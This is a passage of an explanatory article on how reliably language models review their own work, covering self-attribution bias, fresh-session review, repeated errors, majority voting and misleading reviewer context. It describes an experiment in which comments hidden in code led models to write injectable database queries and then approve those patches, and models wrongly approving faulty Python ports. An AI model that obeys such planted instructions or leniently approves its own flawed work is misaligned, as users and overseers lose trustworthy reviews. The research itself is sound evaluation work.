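Tsui also looked for the label's effect inside two small models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the end of the error, with the error in the model's turn and then in the user's, and averaged the difference over many problems. Subtracting that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn made the numbers more like those for a user's error. On the grade-school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while an equally large change in a random direction raised it only to 2.8%.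 So the model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error, although the subtraction closed less than half of the gap to 65.2%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

### How much this helps with a model's own mistakes

Tsui's main results come from errors that the models had not made themselves, in problems they could often solve. A model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it lacks the knowledge to solve. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them into the user's turn. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

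This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone deciding whether to open a new session. Much of what a new session does is move the work into a user's turn, and here that left about nine in ten mistakes uncorrected. Tsui can't tell how many of those mistakes the models knew enough to catch. The three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model may recognize more of its mistakes, but some errors will remain no matter how many new sessions are used.

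The main test also differs from a review because nobody asks the model to check anything. When the error is in its own turn, the model continues writing that turn, but when a user states the wrong answer, the model replies in a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of starting a new turn.

Chen and colleagues came closer to a review by asking for a check every time. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some versions they also repeated the false step in a user message, a calculator's output or a block labelled as memory. Llama 3.3 70B never named the error in 30 math problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The model named the error in 60% of cases when a user message repeated it and in 87% when the memory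 block did. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task they tried, the best placement produced a significant gain of 23 to 93 percentage points.

Repeating the false step inside the model's own reasoning, as a control, barely helped, so the gain didn't come just from drawing attention to the step. Warning the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors didn't work either. Qwen2.5 72B named 3% of the errors after that warning, 17% after a plain request for an audit, and 70% when the error was in the memory block.

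The final answers hardly changed in any of this. The models often reached the right result without mentioning the false step, which would still count as a miss in a review.

Chen and colleagues used only problems where the model had failed to correct the false step unprompted, so their percentages don't show how common that failure is. The repetition helped little with models that already named most of the errors without it.

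### Ratings of code the model has just written

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested something much closer to everyday self-review, because the models wrote the work and made their own mistakes. The task was to fix real problems in open-source software, using a collection called SWE-bench, where each problem comes with tests that show whether a fix works. A model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared three arrangements:

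- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the patch is in a user turn at the start of a new conversation.

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two good patches are rated 5 and 9 and two bad ones are rated 2 and 6, the good patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

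The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn. This means the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in 100 after a previous turn and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

The ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct ones, so the model got worse at telling the two apart, and a stricter threshold can't fully repair that. If the model had added a point to every rating, the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

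An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging patches by reading them, given how many planted errors AI reviewers miss in scientific papers. These patches may have been unusually easy to tell apart, and the drop could be larger or smaller on harder material.

The researchers also tested approval decisions. They hid comments in the code that told the model to do something unsafe, such as building a database query in a way that lets attackers insert their own commands. They kept only the patches where the model had obeyed, then asked it to rate the security risk or to say whether the project should accept the patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Because all of these patches were unsafe, the experiment didn't test whether the model would also approve more safe patches when they were presented as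 its own.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, the average risk ratings mostly stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The patch's position in the conversation did affect the ratings. A fresh session can therefore help even if the user mentions that the same model wrote the work.

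Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code and found no consistent change in the bias. Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the tasks differ. Tsui's models could still correct an error they met partway through an answer, while these models were judging work they had already delivered.

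The bias is easy to overlook in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. Khullar and colleagues found the largest shifts when a model judged its own output, and often little or none when it judged another model's. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code could therefore conclude that same-session review works well, and choose a threshold that lets through too many bad patches once the model reviews its own code. Tests that plant errors in scientific papers can't reveal this bias either, because the reviewers didn't write the papers.

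All ten models showed the bias in some settings, but not in every one. Khullar and colleagues tested only short conversations, though people often use coding agents in sessions with many turns.

### Song's comparison of review sessions

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the same session with a fresh one on listing errors, a broader task than rating a patch. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. The same model reviewed every piece three times in each arrangement, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors.

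Song's main measure is F1, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when precision (P) and recall (R) are both high. The first version of the paper reported an F1 of 28.6% for a fresh session and 24.6% for the same session, with a p-value of 0.008, meaning a gap as large as the one tested would rarely arise by chance.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song audited the records behind this result. In one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's own unedited output and excluded the run. Without that run, the same-session F1 rose to 27.1%, and the remaining 1.5-point difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

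The original test had also used only the first run, in which review in a fresh session happened to do better, with an F1 of 37.2% against 25.7% for review in the same session. In the second run, same-session review did better, with 28.6% against 25.0%.

The table shows the averages after the exclusion. Song also tried a second pass in the same session and a fresh session that received the original request along with the work.

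| Arrangement | Precision | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 26.2% | 71.7% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second pass | 21.0% | 77.3% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 72.9% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, work and request | 27.4% | 78.2% | 23.8% |

The fresh session missed slightly more of the planted errors than the same session. Its F1 was slightly higher only because its precision was higher. That difference in precision is hard to interpret, because Song's program counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as wrong, including correct reports of errors that were already in the work.

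Song has since corrected the first paper, which now makes the narrower claim that someone who wants a second review should run it in a fresh session. The second pass in the same session scored well below the fresh session (p = 0.004 after correcting for several comparisons). But the prompt for the second pass asked the model to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so the model may well have left out errors it had already reported. It makes more sense to count what both passes found together, and on that count a second look in the same session wasn't clearly worse. In the first run, the two same-session passes together matched 53 of the 150 errors, while two fresh-session reviews together matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song paired.

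### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where the work appeared in the conversation. In Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn setup, the patch appeared only in the assistant's turn. According to Song's script, the same-session request included the full text of the work, so it also appeared in a user turn. Chen and colleagues found that models were much more likely to point out an error when it was repeated in a user message. Song may therefore have unintentionally removed most of the bias from the same-session reviews. This is a guess, because there is no record of the prompts these sessions actually received.

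The source of the errors could also matter. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged exactly what they had just generated, including their own mistakes. Song's errors came from separate sessions, after the model had finished the work. A model may be more likely to object to a change it didn't make in that conversation.

The type of question may also matter. A model can easily be generally lenient when it gives a whole patch a single rating. Song asked for a list of specific errors under five headings, with the location and grounds for each, and a model following that prompt has to examine particular passages. None of these studies compared ratings with lists while keeping everything else the same.

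Finally, Song's experiment may have been too noisy to detect a modest benefit. The fresh session's F1 ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% between runs with the same model and the same 30 pieces of work. The matching program may also have scored the fresh session too low, because it compared the wording of the reviews with descriptions in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean.

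Together, the studies suggest that the label on the work can have a large effect when a model rates text in its own turn. They don't show that a fresh session generally finds more errors than a careful same-session review with the work pasted back in.

### The effect of a long session

Apart from any effect on leniency, a fresh session may also help by checking a wider range of features. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol worked on reproducing an existing program called delta. After 8.2 hours, the researchers resumed the session and also started two new ones from the same code. Over the next hour, 52 of the resumed session's 55 checks rechecked syntax highlighting (the colouring of code). Only one of the 173 tests that the program was still failing concerned this feature, and the session passed no additional tests. The new sessions checked 37 and 22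 features in their first hour, compared with 6 for the resumed one, and began passing more tests within half an hour.

A self-review at the end of such a session could go wrong in the same way, by returning to whatever the model was last working on. But the evidence is one resumed run on one task. On two other tasks the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a percentage point.

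### Setting up the review

A fresh session is still the better default. It requires little extra processing. Song estimates that a review needs about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. A fresh session also avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, and none of these studies found it significantly worse than reviewing in the same session.

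Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding tool Claude Code, likewise recommends having a subagent (a separate instance of the model with its own context) review the changes, so that the reviewer sees the code and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. The guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and suggests asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. It also recommends giving the model tests to run wherever possible, and a test gives the same result whether the code appears in the user's turn or the model's own.

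Users of such tools should check whether a "review" command starts a separate context. Some do, including Claude Code's, while a typed follow-up such as "now check your work" stays in the same session.

The fresh session still needs to know what the work is supposed to do. In Song's study, fresh sessions scored lower when they received the original request along with the work than when they received the work alone, but the difference was not significant after correction, so it is a weak reason to withhold the requirements.

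If a user has to stay in the same session, perhaps because the model needs files or decisions that are hard to transfer, it makes sense to paste the work into a new message and ask for specific errors and their locations rather than an overall score. This follows from Chen and colleagues' results and from the small gap in Song's, although nobody has directly tested whether it helps. Asking the model to grade its work in the same reply that contains it is best avoided.

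A team that reviews a lot of its own model's work can test whether the model reviews better in the same session or a fresh one. The test has to use work the model wrote itself, because the bias may not appear when it reviews anyone else's. Suppose the model writes 200 functions and tests show that 60 are wrong. The model reviews all 200 in the sessions where it wrote them and again in fresh ones, and the team counts the misses among the 60 and the false alarms among the other 140. The errors caught in only one kind of session show which kind is better at catching them. For documents, where no program can find the errors, someone has to find them by hand first.

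## Finding the errors a model repeats in every session

A new session starts with an empty conversation but uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that hold what the model has learned. A new session can therefore remove self-attribution bias, which depends on what the conversation shows, but not a mistaken belief, such as the one behind the wrong divisor in the averaging function.

### Models reviewing their own Python ports

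Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested self-review on programs moved from Python 2 to Python 3. Some code runs in both versions but gives different results. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so 5/2 gives 2. In Python 3, 5/2 gives 2.5, and a programmer who wants 2 has to write 5//2. If a model leaves the single slash in place, the code still runs without an error but returns a different number.

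The researchers wrote 60 short Python 2 functions. Twenty contained traps like this one, twenty used features with an obvious replacement in Python 3, and twenty were controls that needed no change, such as a function that returns a + b. Eleven models, from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.1 8B, ported every function three times, with the request worded differently each time. A program ran the ports and compared their results with the original code's. Both the value and its type had to match, so the whole number 2 and the decimal 2.0 counted as different.

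On the functions with traps, 262 of the 660 ports (39.7%) changed the behaviour, compared with 7.0% on the controls. Across all ports, 32% changed the behaviour when the prompt stressed that other programs relied on the function, compared with 19% when the prompt directly instructed the model to preserve the behaviour.

In a separate call, the researchers gave each model the old function and the port it had written, without telling it that the port was its own, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty ports, a miss rate of 31.7%. An author label or a long conversation can't explain these misses, because the reviews had neither.

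One model approved all of its faulty ports, and the paper quotes three of its reviews. In one, the model correctly wrote that Python 2 rounds when it divides whole numbers and Python 3 doesn't, which proved the port wrong. It then noted that the port used the same division sign, concluded that "the behavior remains the same", and approved it. Another review said that division works the same way in both versions. All three reviews gave the verdict before the reasons, so in the first, the model had already approved the port when it wrote down the difference. Asking for the reasons first might help, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test that.

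Roughly a third of the 262 changes were differences of type alone, such as 2 and 2.0. If these count as equal, the share of ports with changed behaviour falls from 39.7% to about 26.7%. Differences of type can still break a program, since Python doesn't accept 2.0 as a position in a list, but a reviewer could reasonably consider some of them harmless. The paper doesn't report how many of the 83 approvals involved only differences of type.

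### Whether the models with no misses simply reject more

The miss rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. The paper reports results under anonymous labels, and its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Its faulty ports | Faulty ports it approved | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| M4 | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 77% |
| M8 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| M6 | 34 | 7 | 21% |
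| Six others | 123 | 0 | 0% |

Three models account for 70 of the 83 misses, so the average miss rate of 31.7% describes hardly any of the models. Models that made more errors did not tend to miss more of them. M5 changed the behaviour in 65% of its ports of the trap functions, more than any other model, but was one of the six models with no misses.

A reviewer that rejects everything also has a miss rate of zero. We can't rule this out for the six models, because Reddy and colleagues don't report how often they rejected their correct ports. Two of the six, M5 and M11, also changed the behaviour of 38.3% and 28.3% of the control functions, but those figures reflect how they write code, not how strictly they review it.

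Results from another test suggest the six may differ a lot. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A reviewer with a miss rate near zero may therefore be excellent, or it may reject more than half of the correct code.

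Some of the zeros are also based on very few errors. M9 and M10 produced only nine faulty ports each, and a reviewer that misses 28% of such errors would still catch all nine about one time in twenty.

### Errors that stay the same across samples

Reddy and colleagues collected one verdict per port, so their results don't show whether a model that approved a faulty port would approve it again. Tan and colleagues studied repetition directly, using short trivia and science questions. Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, were about as common in the large models they tested as in the small ones, so these errors make up a larger share of a larger model's remaining errors.

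The researchers tested four ways of detecting wrong answers:

- **Probability:** how likely the model considered the words of its answer.
- **Self-assessment:** how much probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.
- **Disagreement:** how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers.
- **Probe:** a small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, that reads the model's internal activity.

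The table gives the AUROC for answers by Llama 3.1 8B to the science questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Self-assessment is the closest of these to a self-review. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across four models and both sets of questions, so it separated some of these errors from correct answers, but not reliably. The probe did better, so a model's internal activity contains some evidence of errors that isn't visible in its answers. Using a probe requires access to that activity, which companies don't normally give to people who use their models through a chat window or an API.

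For the last row, the researchers had a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, read Llama's answer. They trained another probe on Qwen's internal activity and combined the two probes' scores. In a similar test on answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the probe on the model's own activity scored 0.83, a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87, and the combination scored 0.88. Most of the useful signal came from the second model. Tan and colleagues think this works because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

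These models answered without reasoning at length first. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on two sizes of Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if the wrong answers are 7, 7, 7 and 9, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%.

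Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the 32B model on MATH-500, a set of math problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. At the same time, the share of problems on which more than half of the answers were wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average. A model that reasons leaves fewer errors to find, but asking it again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain. The chance also rose when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase isn't just a result of reasoning clearing away the easy problems.

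### Voting over repeated reviews

A common way to use repetition is to run several reviews and go with the majority. Suppose three fresh sessions review the same function, and each has the same chance of flagging it:

| Function | One review flags it | Majority of three flags it | At least one of three flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error the reviewer usually notices | 60% | 65% | 94% |
| Error it rarely notices | 10% | 3% | 27% |
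| Error it takes to be correct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sound function | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |

Majority voting reinforces the verdict a reviewer gives most often. It makes an error that most reviews catch slightly more likely to be reported to the author, and one that few reviews catch even less likely to be. Acting on any single flag catches far more of both but raises nearly three times as many false alarms. If the model consistently treats the divisor in the averaging function as correct, all three reviews will approve it and neither rule will help.

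A single miss rate doesn't show whether a reviewer misses the same errors every time. If it misses 40 of 100 errors, it may have a 60% chance of catching each one in any given review, in which case acting on any flag from three reviews would leave about six uncaught. Or it may catch the same 60 every time, in which case three reviews would still miss the other 40.

In one test of models as judges, repeated votes tended to contain the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models decide several times which of two answers was better and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that errors in different votes are unrelated, and 1 means that the judge is right or wrong on the same items every time. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges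 and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A model's votes can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how often a model picks each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open-weight models, the simulated votes agreed on wrong answers about as much as the real ones did. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition math. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a stable tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, which is present in every new session.

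When a model leans towards a wrong answer, taking a majority vote over more samples makes a correct result less likely. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, majority voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions, but overall accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, because the chance rose a lot on a few others. Even where the samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. This was a small model on very hard questions, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-4.1. On the same set of questions, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on average, and agreement correlated only weakly with correctness (about 0.2).

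Repetition can still catch errors that a reviewer notices some of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models check proofs many times. Majority voting hardly changed the results, but rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw helped a good deal. In their best method, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this cut GPT-5 mini's miss rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Part of the gain probably comes from reading each piece more closely rather than from repetition.

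Some of those apparent false alarms were also correct. The researchers examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 mini had rejected but that were marked correct in the answer key. Ten had critical errors that the human graders had overlooked, six had minor errors, and the objections to the other four were nonsense. For Qwen3 30B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so acting on every flag is a much better rule for a strong reviewer than for a weak one.

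Repeating the review inside the same session looks less promising. Song's second pass scored lower than the first, though its prompt may be part of the reason. Song also reports that in an earlier experiment, extra review rounds produced 62% more false alarms without catching more errors.

The best run of fresh-session reviews matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and adding a second run never raised the total above 64. A mistaken belief can't easily explain the 86 or more errors that both runs missed, because the same model had planted them and described what was wrong with each. A reviewer can evidently miss the same errors in session after session, even when it has the information needed to recognize them.

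### Self-preference and the competence explanation

When models compare two answers, they often favour their own, which researchers call self-preference. The two main explanations are that the model may be biased towards its own work, or that it may be unable to do the task and would accept a similar wrong answer from anyone. Giving the work to an equally capable model that didn't write it would help only in the first case.

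Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate the two. They took questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and measured how likely it was to vote for that answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's unsuccessful answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

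On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%. The probability for other models' wrong answers differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of its apparent self-preference was poor judgment in general. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did favour its own work. It voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

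Across reproductions of four earlier studies, an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant preference, so the summary on the conference's website overstates the result by describing it as no real self-preference in 89.6% of reported instances. The average also includes judges that favored other models' wrong answers over their own, which offset the judges with a real bias. Larger Qwen2.5 models still showed a clear self-preference on several tasks. For the 72B version, it fell from 62 points to 19.3 on MMLU.

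An earlier paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), also found that models wrongly favour their own answers mainly on questions they do badly on. It treated this as a harmful bias and reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduced it. The two papers differ on how much of the problem is due to the model having written the answer itself, and the comparison with other models' wrong answers is the better evidence on that point. When Roytburg and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to their own test, the results were inconsistent, and the Qwen models' preference for their own answers tended to grow.

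The competence explanation is hardly reassuring for someone who relies on self-review, because Llama 3.1 8B still gave more than a third of its vote to wrong answers, and hiding the author wouldn't change that. The results also held when the researchers used only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's own, as one would expect if the judge's belief about the answer matters more than who wrote it. A reviewer may do worse than these judges, since they always had a better answer to choose and a reviewer usually sees only one piece of work.

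### Rerunning the task and checking outside the model

A simple first test is to have the model do the task again instead of reviewing the result. The user opens a few new sessions, gives each one the original request without the earlier answer, and runs all the versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ for some input, at least one version is wrong, and the user can start looking for the error there. This costs little for short code. Reddy and colleagues estimate that repeating all 1,980 of their ports and the reviews would cost about $3.40.

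If the versions agree, that mostly rules out slips. An error that the model makes half the time would turn up in all of three reruns only once in eight tries, but an error that it always makes turns up in every one. To find that kind, the user needs a correct answer from somewhere other than the model. For a port, the old program can supply it. Here is what a function that halves a whole number returns:

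| Input | Original in Python 2 | Port with / | Port with // |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| −5 | −3 | −2.5 | −3 |

The faulty port would pass a test that tries only the input 4 and uses Python's ordinary comparison, which treats 2 and 2.0 as equal. The expected values have to come from running the old code. If the model writes them itself, it may put down 2.5 for the input 5, and the faulty port will pass because the test contains the same mistake.

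If there is no old program, a worked example can serve the same purpose. Anyone can work out that the average of 4, 6 and 8 is 6, but the faulty averaging function returns 9. For a report or paper, the equivalent check is recalculating a figure from the data or opening the cited source.

A team with a set of known errors can also find the ones its reviewer never catches by running the review ten times, in fresh sessions, on each error the reviewer missed. If some of the runs catch the error, more reviews will help, provided the team acts on a flag even when only one review raises it. If none do, the error probably needs an outside check, although a reviewer with a 26% chance of catching it in each run would still miss it ten times in a row about once in twenty.

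## Deciding what to tell the reviewer about the author and the work

Whoever starts a review in a fresh session has to write a new prompt. Suppose the prompt for the averaging function reads: "Our head of statistics wrote this. It should return the average of a list of scores, and it has passed the automated checks. Please confirm that it's ready." The reviewer can't tell that the divisor is wrong without knowing what the function should return. The rest of the message only suggests that the code is fine.

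### What reviewers usually receive

Programmers often submit changes as pull requests, with a title and a description. *LAURA* (2025), a system that writes review comments, passes both to the model along with the file path and the surrounding code, because the changed lines alone may not show the change's purpose. Reviewers may also see the author's name and the results of earlier checks, and they are always given some description of the task.

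| Context | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The author's name and standing | Some authors make more errors than others | The reviewer may excuse an error because it trusts the author |
| A description of the work | The reviewer learns what the work should do | The description may not match what the work really does |
| The wording of the task | The reviewer looks for the errors that matter most | The wording may suggest which answer the user expects |
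| Earlier verdicts and tool results | The reviewer learns where to look | The reviewer may accept a wrong result without checking it |

Human reviewers use the same kinds of information. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that found an association between whether a pull request was accepted and its size, its test results and the author's history of contributions. An author's history can help a reviewer estimate how likely an error is, but the reviewer still has to read the work to find out whether it contains one.

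### Identical code with reassuring or alarming context

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws. They kept the code the same and changed only the sentence or two that introduced it. They tested three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version in two different wordings:

- **Author's standing:** The author was either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, or a newly hired junior developer. The second wording contrasted a long-time contributor known for efficient code with a newcomer whose last contribution had failed for being inefficient.
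- **Wording of the task:** The prompt said either that recognizing safe code prevents delays or that overlooking a flaw can lead to a security breach. The second wording asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.
- **Earlier verdict:** An automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In the second wording, the code had either passed or not passed the checks before merging.

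The test included 435 flawed functions in C and C++, each with a benign counterpart. It also included 970 flawed pieces of Python and 1,242 of Java. These had no benign counterparts, so they can be used to measure misses but not false alarms.

The researchers measured susceptibility as the gap in detection rate between the alarming and reassuring versions, divided by the detection rate with a neutral prompt. It averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's standing. Because the measure is relative, a gap of 10 percentage points counts as 11% for a model that catches 90% of the flaws with a neutral prompt, but 33% for one that catches 30%.

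LLaMA 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, caught 52% of the C and C++ flaws with a neutral prompt but only 11% when the prompt said that recognizing safe code prevents delays. Across all eight models, that sentence lowered detection by an average of 25 percentage points, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security reviews with the danger of a breach, whereas mentioning the benefit of avoiding delays adds a new reason to call code safe. With the other wording, asking the model to find violations raised detection by an average of 16 points, and asking it to verify compliance lowered detection by 3.5.

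The author's standing mainly affected the five open-weight models. On the C and C++ code, their detection rate averaged 18 points higher when the author was the junior developer than when it was the security engineer. For four of the five, most of this gap came from trust in the engineer, which lowered detection by 7 to 17 points compared with a neutral prompt. The contrast between the efficient contributor and the inefficient newcomer produced a larger average gap, 24 points, although efficiency has little to do with security. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in C and C++. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that naming a patch's author hardly changed a model's risk ratings in a fresh session.

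A few models reacted in the opposite way. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the flaws when the code came from the security engineer and 90% when it came from the junior developer. An earlier verdict of "VULNERABLE" lowered its detection rate from 90% to 81%. Mistral Small 3 also caught fewer flaws after an explicit "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE", but it reacted as expected when the prompt gave only a pass or fail result from the code's checks. The researchers can't explain these reversals, so users can't assume that alarming context makes a reviewer stricter.

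An average effect close to zero can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Claude caught 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the security engineer. The researchers read this as two opposite effects that cancel out. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

Context affected detection more for flaws that take reasoning to find, such as a division by zero, than for flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice. Changing the author's standing moved detection by an average of 17.0 points for the first group and 8.6 for the second, and an earlier verdict moved it by 16.8 and 10.5. This is probably because code with a subtle flaw looks mostly correct, so a small influence can change the reviewer's verdict. The exception was the sentence about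 delays, which had a large and almost equal effect on both groups.

The answer format may have made all these effects larger. The models had to give their verdict first, then explain it in at most ten words, and were instructed not to write out their thinking. A reviewer that works through the code before deciding may depend less on the context, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Calculating the threshold and discrimination

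A reviewer that catches fewer flaws after a reassuring sentence may be demanding more evidence before it reports anything, or it may have become worse at telling flawed code from sound code. The formulas from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, measure the two separately:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

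The hit rate is the share of flawed work that the reviewer flags. It equals one minus the miss rate if each flag identifies the real error. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d', is 0 for a reviewer that flags flawed and sound work equally often. The threshold, c, rises as the reviewer becomes less willing to flag anything.

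Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of flawed functions and 40% of sound ones. When told that a senior engineer wrote the code, it flags 50% and 15%. The miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, almost entirely because the reviewer's threshold for flagging, c, rises from −0.29 to 0.52. Its ability to tell flawed functions from sound ones, d', barely changes, from 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 to 0 + 1.04 = 1.04.

The same calculation for LLaMA 3.3 uses its results on the C and C++ functions:

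| Earlier verdict in the prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| "SAFE" | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| "VULNERABLE" | 69.2% | 67.6% | 0.05 | −0.48 |

The earlier verdict moved the threshold a lot, while the differences in d' are small enough to be chance. The other models showed much the same pattern. Across all 48 combinations of model, context and wording, each one-point change in the hit rate came with an average change of 0.994 points in the false alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to flag code.

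However, LLaMA 3.3 could hardly tell the flawed functions from the sound ones even with the neutral prompt. When d' is close to zero, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are almost equal at any threshold, so they must move together. LLaMA 3.3 also had very little discrimination for a misleading sentence to reduce. Gemini 2.5 Pro discriminated best with the neutral prompt, and its rates give a d' of about 0.5 with that prompt and 0.2 with the sentence about delays. That is only one comparison picked from many, but it suggests that context can sometimes lower discrimination too.

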